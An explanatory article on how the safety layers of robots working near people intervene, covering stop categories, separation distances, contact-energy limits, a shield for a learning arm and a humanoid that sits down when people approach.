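# Graceful failure and plain-language explanation in the safety layers of robots that work around people

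## What a robot's safety layer does, and why stopping is not always safe

A robot's safety layer is the hardware and software that check what the robot is doing or is about to do, and can override it to protect people. In factories, it typically consists of fences, light beams and circuits that stop an arm when somebody comes too close. Robots now also work in kitchens, hospitals and streets, where people walk around them freely, but the safety layer still usually intervenes by stopping the robot.

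Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm is carrying a pot of hot soup from a care home's kitchen to the dining room. A resident steps in front of it, and the robot halts in the doorway. Nobody gets hurt, but the pot now hangs at chest height beside a resident with a walking frame, and the cook cannot get out of the kitchen. An amber light blinks on the robot's mast, and nobody in the corridor knows why. If the cook presses the red emergency stop button, the gripper may lose power and drop the pot.

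### Monitor, decision rule and fallback

A safety layer has three parts. The runtime monitor checks whether a safety condition still holds while the robot operates. On the soup carrier, it uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest person. A decision rule determines how to respond, such as by intervening when the distance drops below a set value. The fallback is the behaviour that replaces the normal one when the safety layer intervenes, which here means braking the wheels and freezing the arm.

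The set value is calculated from how far the robot and the person each travel before the robot stops. Suppose the robot rolls at 0.5 metres per second, needs 0.15 seconds to detect a person and react, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.075 metres before braking and 0.125 metres while braking, and stops after a total of 0.65 seconds. Somebody walking briskly towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.04 metres in that time. The two collide unless they started at least 1.24 metres apart, so a rule that triggers braking at one metre is too late to prevent a collision.

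*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is a survey from the company XSpark AI and several universities in mainland China and Hong Kong. It recommends that, for every condition they monitor, designers write down the assumption involved, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event.

The software that plans the route and keeps the pot level sits outside the safety layer. Engineers keep the two apart so that one mistake cannot disable both. If the task software fails to recognise a resident in a grey dressing gown, a monitor that relies on the same camera and program will miss the resident too. The survey therefore recommends running force and collision protection locally, where the task model cannot interfere with it, and keeping it running when the network fails. Separation also makes inspection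 easier, since an engineer can check every line of a program that compares a distance with a number, which nobody can do with a large learned model. But two sensors in separate housings may still share a clock, a power supply or a calibration routine, so a single fault can make both give wrong readings.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert danger. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from a maker of motors and drives, states that users must be able to understand immediately, without instructions, how to operate it. The safety layer triggers a protective stop automatically, and work can resume once the cause of the stop is gone. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires both kinds of stop on every robot system and requires the emergency stop to be independent. According to *Robot stopping functions*,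 part of a robot safety manual, an emergency stop complements safeguarding but cannot replace it, so a robot with an emergency stop button still needs its sensors.

How the machine comes to rest is a separate matter, for which engineers use three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, defines them as follows:

- **Category 0** removes power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A full pot would probably spill.
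- **Category 1** brings the arm to a controlled halt along its programmed path and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the arm to a controlled halt and leaves power on, while the control system checks that the arm stays where it is.

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that keeping the power on lets a robot restart faster and reduces wear. The robot may restart without anyone pressing a button, provided its sensors confirm that no worker is left in the guarded space.

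People often pair the protective stop with category 2 and the emergency stop with a power cut, as Samson (2015) does in *How to Handle Protective and Emergency Stops with Robotiq Grippers*. This set-up is common but not required, because the manual behind *Robot stopping functions* lets the installer choose category 0 or 1 for either kind of stop.

The categories describe power to the arm, but whether the pot stays in the gripper depends on the gripper and where it gets its power. Robotiq's *Maintaining Grip During Emergency Stop with E‑Pick* explains that a suction gripper powered through the robot's wrist loses its vacuum in an emergency stop and drops the object. It suggests powering the gripper through a cable from the main controller or from a backup supply, and placing a mechanical support under the part where the design allows. The finger grippers in Samson's account lock mechanically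 and keep hold without power. *Safety risks related to tools/work pieces*, from the manual for ABB's two-armed IRB 14000, warns that the robot's gripper is not built to hold objects when power fails. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide*, for a laboratory robot, tells users to clear away anything the robot may have dropped before they restart it.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

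Engineers call a design fail-safe when a failure leaves it in a state that does little or no harm. In a lift, the tension of the cable holds the brakes off, and if the cable snaps, the brakes latch onto the rails. A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, usually because it has spares. An aircraft has no safe way to switch off in flight, so some carry three identical navigation units and a circuit that compares them, which lets the system ignore a unit whose output differs from the other two.

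Graceful degradation means giving up speed, function or autonomy in planned steps instead of losing everything at once. A robot might slow down, keep to a smaller area, or switch off a skill that depends on a broken sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that each reduced mode must have its own explicit limits. For example, if one scanner on a soup-carrying robot fails, the robot has a blind side, and slowing to half speed does not remove it.

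One machine can use all of these. The soup carrier could have spring-loaded wheel brakes that engage when power fails (fail-safe), a backup battery for the gripper (fail-operational), and a slow mode that blocks turns towards the blind side (graceful degradation).

### When a halt is the wrong safe state

Fail-safe design requires knowing which state is harmless. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, that usually means stopped. According to the survey, no single response is safe for every robot, and stopping can be dangerous when a machine is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot.

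The clearest example of an unsafe stop involves a two-legged robot, which needs power to stay upright. A category 0 stop, the most drastic kind, cuts that power and can make the robot fall on someone standing next to it.

A halted robot is also an obstacle. In the care home this is usually just a nuisance, but in a kitchen fire the robot could block a way out. Designers of door locks face a similar problem, because a lock that stays shut when the power fails protects the stockroom, while one that opens lets people escape. An automated car that halts in a traffic lane is also in the way, so its designers may prefer it to pull over.

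Whether stopping is safe also depends on what the robot is carrying. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, notes in its standard for industrial robot applications that a small hot metal bolt can be worse to handle than a large box of paper tissues. Stopping doesn't cool a pot of hot soup, and the robot may hold the pot where somebody will walk into it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that when a robot loses permission to continue partway through a physical action, such as lifting a pan, breaking off there can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal wants engineers to approve an exit for each action in advance, then withdraw permission at random moments in testing and compare what the robot does with the plan.

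The last case is a robot that has already pinned somebody. Safety engineers distinguish transient contact, in which the robot pushes a person who can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the person is clamped and cannot move away, as IBF Solutions' guide to the ISO standard describes it. Stopping ends the danger in a transient contact. In a quasi-static contact, stopping can keep the person squeezed, and the robot needs to back off or go slack. The grippers show how hard this is to design for. A gripper that locks when it loses power will keep hold of a pot, but presumably also of a trapped finger. ABB's gripper lets go of objects when power fails, but a person can also force it open by hand.

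The case that stopping can be unsafe rests mostly on manufacturers' warnings and engineering argument, and the sources give no count of injuries caused by stops. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post, but this is as much evidence for stopping as against it. OSHA lists as one possible cause that the worker could enter the guarded space without triggering a protective stop, and a stop at that moment might well have prevented the injury.

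### The case for the plain stop

There is a good argument for simply halting, because a stop requires very little information about the robot's surroundings. To retreat, a robot has to detect what is behind it, and to put down its load, it has to find a clear surface. But the fault that triggered the fallback may be in the sensors that supply this information. Cutting power works even when the software is badly malfunctioning.

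Stopping is also predictable. If a robot always freezes, a cook who knows this can tell where it will be in two seconds. If it sometimes freezes, sometimes reverses and sometimes lowers its arm, the cook has to guess. Nobody could learn several different responses in the instant that Kollmorgen allows for the red button.

A stop is also easier to certify. An assessor has to be convinced that it works when triggered, even after a component fails. If five fallbacks replace the stop, the assessor needs the same evidence for each one, as well as evidence that the robot selects the right one and evidence of what happens when it switches fallbacks partway through.

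These advantages are greatest in the workplaces that the ISO standard covers, where there are adult workers and no general public. The standard excludes service robots, household robots and machines that lift or transport people, so it doesn't cover the soup carrier. The plain stop should remain the last resort, with gentler responses tried first. Each of these should be shown to improve on stopping before it is added, because some are worse, such as a retreat that depends on an unreliable rear sensor.

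### False stops and missed hazards

A false stop is an intervention when there was no danger. A missed hazard is a danger the safety layer did not react to. Suppose the monitor gives each moment a danger score *s* and intervenes when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. The false-stop rate is the probability that *s* > *t* when there is no danger, and the missed-hazard rate is the probability that *s* ≤ *t* when there is. Some harmless moments look dangerous and some dangerous ones look harmless, so the two sets of scores overlap. Within that overlap, raising *t* lowers the false-stop rate but raises the missed-hazard rate. The soup carrier's designers could widen its limit from 1.24 to 2 metres and miss fewer people who break into a run, but the robot would then stop for residents who are only walking past. To lower both rates at once, they need better information, such as a sensor that detects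 which way a person is heading.

When real danger is rare, most of a robot's safety stops will be false alarms, even if its monitor is accurate. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 people a day and one of them is in real danger. A monitor that catches 99% of dangers and misjudges only 2% of harmless encounters will produce about 20 false stops for every justified one. These numbers are invented, but false alarms typically outnumber real detections in any search for rare events. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends counting unnecessary interruptions separately from justified ones, because a robot that keeps stopping may be safe but useless. False stops can also reduce safety if they create pressure to resume work quickly. OSHA warns that under such pressure, employers and workers overlook safety functions and fail to notice where other people are standing.

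The choice of fallback affects how likely danger must be before the robot should intervene. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *L* the harm that an intervention would prevent and *C* the harm or disruption caused by an unnecessary one. Intervening is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 100 and *C* is 10 for a jarring stop, the robot should wait until danger is about 9% likely. If *C* is 1 for a gentle slowdown that prevents the same harm, it should act at about 1%. This gives a reason to slow down at a lower probability of danger than would justify stopping. However, slowing down sometimes prevents less harm than stopping does, and nobody has trustworthy values of *p*, *C* and *L* for a care-home corridor.

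### Signals, explanations and calibrated trust

The amber light on the soup carrier is a warning signal. OSHA classes flashing lights, whistles and horns as awareness devices, for use alongside other safeguards. A signal alerts people that something is happening, while an explanation covers what happened, why, and what would let work resume. On the soup carrier, the explanation could be a line on a screen: "Stopped because a person is within 1.24 metres of the pot. Will continue when the doorway is clear."

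The part of the explanation about resuming can matter most. In another accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued its program and struck the worker. OSHA points to missing safeguards and a failure to lock off the power, and a message on a screen would not have replaced either precaution. But the worker needed to know what would set the robot moving again. The survey's list is longer when a person has to take over control: the robot's current state, the hazard it detected, the task under way, its limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond.

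Explanations also affect how much people rely on a robot. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the robot is. Overtrust is reliance beyond that, and people can also trust a robot too little. After the twentieth false stop of the day, the care-home staff may start shoving the robot through the doorway without checking why it stopped. A resident who has seen it stop correctly fifty times may step in front of it on the day its scanner is dirty. More trust would improve how the staff respond but put the resident in more danger, so a survey in which people report trusting a robot more after it explained itself does not establish that they are safer around it.

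## A robot arm that slows down before it stops

An industrial arm beside a worker is the best-understood case of a robot that responds to danger in steps. The arm is bolted to the floor, so stopping it is usually safe, but if the worker reaches across a shared bench every few seconds, an arm that stops each time will get little done. Engineers therefore slow the arm as the person comes closer, or let it touch the person at a speed too low to cause injury.

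### Speed and separation monitoring

In speed and separation monitoring, the safety layer measures the distance between the arm and the nearest person and keeps the arm slow enough to stop before they meet. The smallest gap it may allow is the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) takes the formula for this distance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that ISO published in 2016:

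*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *D*ₛ + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

The first three terms are the ones in the soup carrier's calculation: the person's travel at speed *v*ₕ during the reaction time *T*ᵣ and the braking time *T*ₛ, the robot's travel at speed *v*ᵣ before it brakes, and its braking distance *D*ₛ. The rest allow for imperfect sensing:

- *C* is the intrusion allowance, meaning how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
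- *Z*ₕ and *Z*ᵣ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If nobody measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and the last three terms add up to 0.3 metres. At 1.0 metre per second the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, and at 0.25 metres per second it needs 0.075 seconds. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, which gives these distances in metres:

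| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Robot travel during reaction | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Robot stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Intrusion and position allowances | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 | 0.61 |

Slowing to a quarter of the speed roughly halves the required distance. Most of the reduction comes from the arm stopping sooner, which gives the person less time to walk towards it. Slowing further soon stops helping, because even a barely moving arm needs 0.46 metres in this example. The person still covers 0.16 metres during the reaction time, and the allowances stay the same.

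To let people come closer than that, engineers need faster or more accurate sensing. *Toward safe close-proximity human-robot interaction with standard industrial robots* (Rossano, Lasota and Shah, 2014) describes a system that adjusts an ordinary industrial arm's speed to the measured distance without changing the arm's hardware. Its delay stayed below 9.64 milliseconds with 95% probability and below 14.08 milliseconds with 99.99% probability. If the whole reaction in the worked example took 14 milliseconds instead of 100, the faster arm would need about 22 centimetres less distance. But the remaining 0.01% still matters. Lasota's 2014 master's thesis on the same work, *Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration*, describes the system as soft real-time, which means it normally meets its deadlines but does not guarantee them.

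Some published distances are much shorter than those in the table. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives 0.236 metres for a Universal Robots UR10e arm at its top speed of 5 metres per second. That figure leaves out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about where the person is. It also assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres, whereas an arm braking evenly from that speed would travel 25 centimetres in that time.

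The simplest way to apply the formula is to divide the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a layout in which the arm runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone, and makes a protective stop when they enter the red zone. A finer method is to solve the formula for the highest speed that the measured distance allows. With the numbers above, a person 0.8 metres away would limit the arm to about 0.5 metres per second. The controller then scales down all the joint speeds by the same factor so that the arm keeps to its path.

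Zones can also be larger than the work requires. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) recorded where operators stood over several shifts and used the heatmap to design a protective field. In two working factory cells, they found that the field could shrink by about 17% and measured a 9% rise in productivity. Their software only recommends a layout, which people then review as part of the risk assessment. The review matters because the heatmap shows where the usual operators stand, and a cleaner or visitor may stand elsewhere.

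### Power and force limiting

Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before anyone can touch it, which rules out tasks such as handing over a tool. Power and force limiting allows a moving arm to touch a person, as long as the contact stays below a threshold for pain or injury. Slowing down is especially effective here because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm at a quarter of its speed carries a sixteenth of the energy.

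The thresholds depend on the part of the body. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses limits for blunt contact from the final draft of the revised ISO standard: 1.6 joules for the chest, 0.49 for the hand and 0.11 for the face. One joule is roughly the energy of a 100-gram apple that has fallen one metre. The arm in the paper's experiments had an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. For that mass, the limits correspond to speeds of about 0.87 metres per second for the chest, 0.48 for the hand and 0.23 for the face.

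The tool's shape also affects how fast the arm may move. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of where such limits come from, explains that the permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by the contact area, and that the permitted speed rises in proportion to the area. If a new gripper halves the contact area, the arm may move only half as fast. Thumm and colleagues set the limit for a sharp edge that clamps a hand against a table at 0.02 joules, or about 0.1 metres per second for the same arm. If the hand is free to move away, the limit is 0.375 joules.

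These speed limits are still needed even if the arm stops when it detects a collision. Thumm and colleagues note that the force peaks before the arm can react, so stopping mainly reduces the squeezing that follows. They also dispute a simpler rule in the draft standard, under which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. They argue that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed and that even a light one can injure somebody with a sharp tool. Their own arm would exceed the energy limit for the face, since 4.3 kilograms moving at that speed carries 0.13 joules.

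Both methods are now part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066 and made power and force limiting mandatory for this kind of application. However, the pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body are in an informative annex, which is not binding. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists a new test for the maximum force of one class of robot among the changes. The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few, according to *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design. According to the same article, ISO/TS 15066 is expected to become a standard of its own eventually.

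### Slowing down or going around

A robot arm that keeps to a fixed path has to wait if somebody stands in the way. An arm that can reroute may take a longer path, but it can move faster because it stays further from the person. Two experiments compared rerouting with simpler behaviour and reached different conclusions about how safe participants felt.

*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a robot that planned its movements around people with one that always took the shortest path. Participants shared a task with each. They finished 5.57% faster with the adaptive robot, yet kept 15.1% further from it and reported in questionnaires that they felt safer and more comfortable. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3% and the participants' by 2.96%, and person and robot spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously.

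In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (2022), Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which both versions of the arm followed speed and separation monitoring. One slowed down along a fixed path, and the other replanned its whole movement every 50 milliseconds. Forty-eight students and staff at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan sat at a table sorting small parts while the arm moved cubes past them. Each spent four minutes with each version, and the order varied between participants.

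Rerouting cut the arm's average time per cube from 20.0 to 11.8 seconds, but participants ranked the fixed path as the safest version and rerouting as the least safe. Heart rates and ratings of nervousness, however, did not differ significantly between the two. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that the rerouting arm seemed less safe because it sometimes moved faster and was harder to predict. This may also explain why the result differs from Lasota and Shah's, whose participants compared rerouting with an arm that did not plan around them.

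The other two versions slowed the arm further when the participant's heart rate rose. This made the arm less productive without making participants feel safer. On the fixed path, participants felt slightly less safe and more nervous with the heart-rate control, although the differences were only just statistically significant. Tusseyeva and colleagues suspect that the extra stops caused this. Participants felt safer after their first four minutes, whichever version they had started with.

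These results are a reason not to assume that slower is always better. They also don't show whether an explanation would help, because the participants received no details about the four versions. A participant who knew that the arm was swinging wide to keep its distance might have ranked it differently.

Tusseyeva and colleagues point out that rerouting saves time when a person blocks the path for several seconds, as in their experiment. If the person only reaches across briefly, waiting can be faster than a detour. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a maximum speed from each of the two safety methods, and a planner could use such limits to compare a slow direct path with a faster detour.

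### A stopping path behind every step

So far, the arm's task software has been predictable enough for engineers to know roughly where the arm will go. That changes when the arm learns its movements by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a safety layer, called a shield, for such an arm. The shield checks only the movements that the learned software requests, so engineers don't need to inspect the software itself.

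The learned software chooses a new target for the joints five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second, and each cycle works as follows:

1. The shield plans the next 4 milliseconds of movement, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path that ends in a full stop.
2. It calculates all the space the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
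3. If the planned movement and the braking manoeuvre both stay clear of that space, the arm carries out the planned movement.
4. Otherwise, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and takes each new step only if it can still stop safely afterwards, so it always has a safe way to stop, however bad the next request from the learned software is. Backup controllers in other robots work on the same principle. The arm doesn't have to finish braking, because the shield checks again 4 milliseconds later. If the person has moved away by then, the arm can speed up again, so a brief intervention may look like a slowdown.

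Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using motion recordings of a person who walked up to a table and worked with a wrench. Without the shield, the moving arm hit the simulated person in about 20% of attempts to reach a random target, and with the shield it never did. The arm reached its target about 65% of the time either way. In about 10% of the shielded attempts, the simulated person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which the shield's definition of safety allows.

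The shield helped more in a second test, in which the person blocked the shortest path. Only the shielded software learned to get around the person. Thumm and Althoff explain such gains by noting that a collision ends a training attempt, so preventing collisions gives the software more chances to learn. But the recordings could not show how a real person would react to the arm, because the simulated person moved the same way whatever the arm did.

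### Allowing safe contact

The original shield stops the arm before any contact, so it cannot be used for handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks for training robots to work with people, added a mode that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it touches anyone. At that speed, the last 10 centimetres of a handover would take 20 seconds.

The version by Thumm and colleagues replaces this single speed with the energy limits described above. Every cycle, it calculates which parts of a person's body the arm could reach and whether the arm could clamp them against a table, a wall or another part of itself. It rules out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part or if the arm is moving away from the surface. If it cannot rule out clamping, it applies the stricter limit.

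To compare this shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along its path under each method, as a percentage of what it would have covered with no safety layer. These are the results for a blunt tool:

| Safety method | Path completed |
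|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit contact energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy, checking whether clamping is possible | 92.6% |

The fixed zone kept the arm still for most of the session, because people doing close work at a table are nearly always inside it. The largest gain came from waiting until the last possible moment to stop, which recovered about half of the path. Allowing gentle contact added another 23 percentage points, and checking for clamping added 10 more.

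Tests on a real arm gave similar results. With a person working in its reach, the arm achieved 93.7% of its unshielded performance under the new shield and 55.9% when it had to stop before contact. It barely slowed between pick-up points under the new shield, but often slowed sharply or halted when it had to stop before contact. The unshielded performance came from simulation because running the arm near a person without protection would have been dangerous.

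Thumm and colleagues also tested the arm in collisions. They drove it into a certified force gauge with four tool shapes and with settings for five parts of the body, five times for each combination, and no reading exceeded the limit. They then made it strike a pendulum of varying weight and calculated the energy of each blow from how high the pendulum swung. All the results were below the chosen limits. The swing height reflects only the energy transferred to the pendulum, which may be less than the arm carried.

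These collision tests are good evidence that the shield controls the arm as intended when it has the right information. But the researchers entered the position of the simulated body part manually, so the tests do not show whether a sensor would have detected a real hand in time. The tests also did not measure how people feel about working beside an arm that might bump into them.

### Blind spots, fast movements and lost work

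The formula for protective distance allows for error in measuring a person's position, but not for missing the person altogether. If a crate hides a worker from the camera, the calculated distance is meaningless. Most of the experiments avoided this problem by using motion capture, in which several cameras track the body. Tusseyeva and colleagues used 12 such cameras and had participants wear a suit covered in markers, which few factories could ask their staff to wear. Thumm and colleagues note that their method also works with laser scanners and depth cameras, but it still needs a known limit on the measurement error and delay.

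People can also move faster than the safety layer is designed for. Thumm and Althoff assumed a maximum of 2 metres per second, while the later shield uses 1.6, and both figures come from the same standard. Suppose somebody lunges at 3 metres per second towards the arm in the worked example, just as the arm reaches its protective distance. If the arm was moving at 1.0 metre per second, it will still be moving at almost 0.3 metres per second when it hits the person, even if none of the 0.3-metre allowance was needed for anything else. At an initial speed of 0.25 metres per second, it stops just in time. Slowing down early therefore gives some protection even when people move faster than assumed.

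The energy limits also assume that people do not move into the arm in a way that hurts them. A worker who swings a hand into the arm adds speed that the calculation leaves out. The later shield also needs a model of every surface the arm could clamp someone against, so moving a heavy trolley next to the bench could make its check unreliable.

Stricter assumptions would reduce these risks but cause more false stops. The fixed zone in the comparison above, for example, blocked most of the arm's work, even though the energy-limited shield could keep the arm moving within its limits for nearly all of the same recordings. Ordinary sensors would probably add more false stops, such as when they mistake a coat on a hook for a person. Experiments with motion capture provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

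Even necessary interventions make production harder to plan. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) identifies safety stops as a major source of random variation in how long a robot takes to complete a task. It reports that neural networks trained to predict how much the safety layer would slow the arm improved estimates of task times. The networks do not control the safety layer, so a wrong prediction would disrupt the schedule but would not endanger anyone.

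Workers can sometimes get other work done while a slow arm runs. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that shared a production line in Korea with human workers and paused or slowed when they needed to load or remove material. Its cycle was long enough for the operator to run electrical checks on finished parts in the meantime. A fair test of a slowdown therefore has to count what the person and the robot produce together, not just the robot's speed.

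## A humanoid that sits down instead of losing power

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only by continually correcting its balance, so its safety layer needs a way to lower it gently before the power goes off. Agility Robotics, of Salem, Oregon, makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, whose newest version can sit down when somebody comes near.

### How a standing robot falls

The simplest model treats the robot as a point mass on a rigid, weightless rod that pivots on the floor. If the mass is at height *L* and the rod leans at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity tips it further at an increasing rate:

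θ″ = (*g*/*L*) sin θ

Here θ″ is the angular acceleration and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. For small angles, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and a robot that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ follows

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ), where τ = √(*L*/*g*)

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, soon grows exponentially. With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, the time constant τ is about 0.30 seconds. Once the fall is under way, the lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.30 seconds, and a lean that starts at 2 degrees reaches 45 degrees in roughly 1.2 seconds. The full equation gives almost the same answer. By that equation, a bystander gets little warning, because the robot takes about 0.7 seconds to go from 2 to 10 degrees, which is barely noticeable, and only another 0.7 seconds to hit the floor.

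A 65-kilogram robot releases about 570 joules in that fall (65 × 9.81 × 0.9). The energy-limited arm in the previous section may carry at most 1.6 joules when it touches somebody's chest. A person under the robot would absorb only part of the energy, but even 1% of it would exceed the arm's limit.

The weight in this example is typical. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give an average of 66 kilograms for current humanoids. Their report comes from the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It warns that a machine this size could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person under it.

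The model leaves out the robot's feet and joints. A 2-degree lean moves the centre of mass by only 3 centimetres, and flat feet with locked ankles might still keep the robot upright. If the joints go slack, the knees fold and the robot crumples instead of toppling like a rod. The model best fits a robot with locked joints that has already tipped past the edge of its feet.

An industrial arm is usually made safe by locking its joints and cutting its power. Prather and Keller advise engineers to assume that a humanoid locked in position is unstable. A robot can rest without power only if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. That area changes with every step as the robot walks, and the power may be cut while one foot is in the air.

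### From a power cut to a planned descent

As an example of how future standards could classify robots, the study group ranks what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state |
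| 4 | The robot always moves so that a failure or power loss will not endanger anyone nearby |

A sublevel of level 3 adds enough reserve power in the joints to finish the movement after the main supply fails. Level 4 needs no last-second movement. In the rod model, the first small lean determines which way the robot falls, so a robot that keeps its weight slightly away from a nearby person would collapse away from them. This doesn't work if people are standing on both sides.

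Digit's history shows why engineers moved beyond the first level. *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' account of its safety work, explains that the third generation's only safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with it failed. Stopping when the signal disappears, a sensible precaution for an arm, created a new hazard for Digit.

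By 2025, the company had put a safety controller on board. Edwards (2025), in *Agility Robotics adds new capabilities to its humanoid robot*, lists it alongside these features:

- a category 1 stop
- an emergency stop button on the robot and another on a wireless pendant
- Functional Safety over EtherCAT, a communication protocol that lets safety devices detect lost or corrupted messages.

The onboard controller can step in when Digit's main software makes a bad decision, and the controlled stop also covers a lost connection. But a category 1 stop still ends with the power off, so it helps only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power. Prather and Keller point out that people can use a button on the robot only when it is safe to touch the robot, and the robot could fall on anyone close enough to press it, whereas people can use the pendant from a distance.

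Agility Robotics concluded that these measures did not guarantee people's safety, and it kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers. At a trade show in 2025, its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise called a robot "cooperative" if it can share a space with people without handling the same object at the same time, and "collaborative" if it can also handle the same object as a person at the same time.

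### What Digit 5 does

Agility Robotics' press release *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (15 September 2026) introduced Digit 5, the version of its robot meant to work without barriers. The robot continuously looks for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement as quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Tangermann also reports that Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. Digit 5 also uses lights or other visual cues and sounds to alert people when it is about to move.

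The new robot needs better protection partly because it is much heavier. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives its weight as 284 pounds (129 kilograms). The Digit that went on sale in 2023 weighed 140 pounds, according to *Agility Robotics unveils human-shaped robots designed for warehouse work* (Tech Newsday, 2023). If Digit 5's centre of mass is also at 0.9 metres, a fall would release about 1,140 joules, twice as much as for the robot in the example.

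The public demonstration of the sitting behaviour is a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The video shows that a working robot can make the movement, but not how often it detects people in time or whether it can get down after a fault. Sitting down when a person approaches is also different from the responses to faults and power loss in the study group's ranking, since a robot that does it reliably could still collapse when its battery fails.

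The company's claim that people can work safely near Digit 5 does not yet have comparable evidence from customers' sites. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports more than 65,000 hours of operation and nine current customer sites. But earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about the safety of a robot that shares an aisle with people.

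Koetsier reports that customers will get early access to Digit 5 in mid-2027, with wider availability late that year. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* gave an earlier schedule, with early units reaching customers in December 2026 and wider deployment after the company had gathered safety data.

### Is sitting down safer?

Sitting takes longer than standing still, and a person keeps walking in the meantime. If Digit 5 needs 0.1 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit, somebody approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2.6 metres before it finishes. The robot could also fall on the way down. To illustrate how designers might allow for this, Prather and Keller use a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed. For a robot 1.8 metres tall, that brings the total to about 4.4 metres, compared with 1.19 metres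 for the faster arm in the previous section, so somebody who steps round a corner 2 metres away is already too close.

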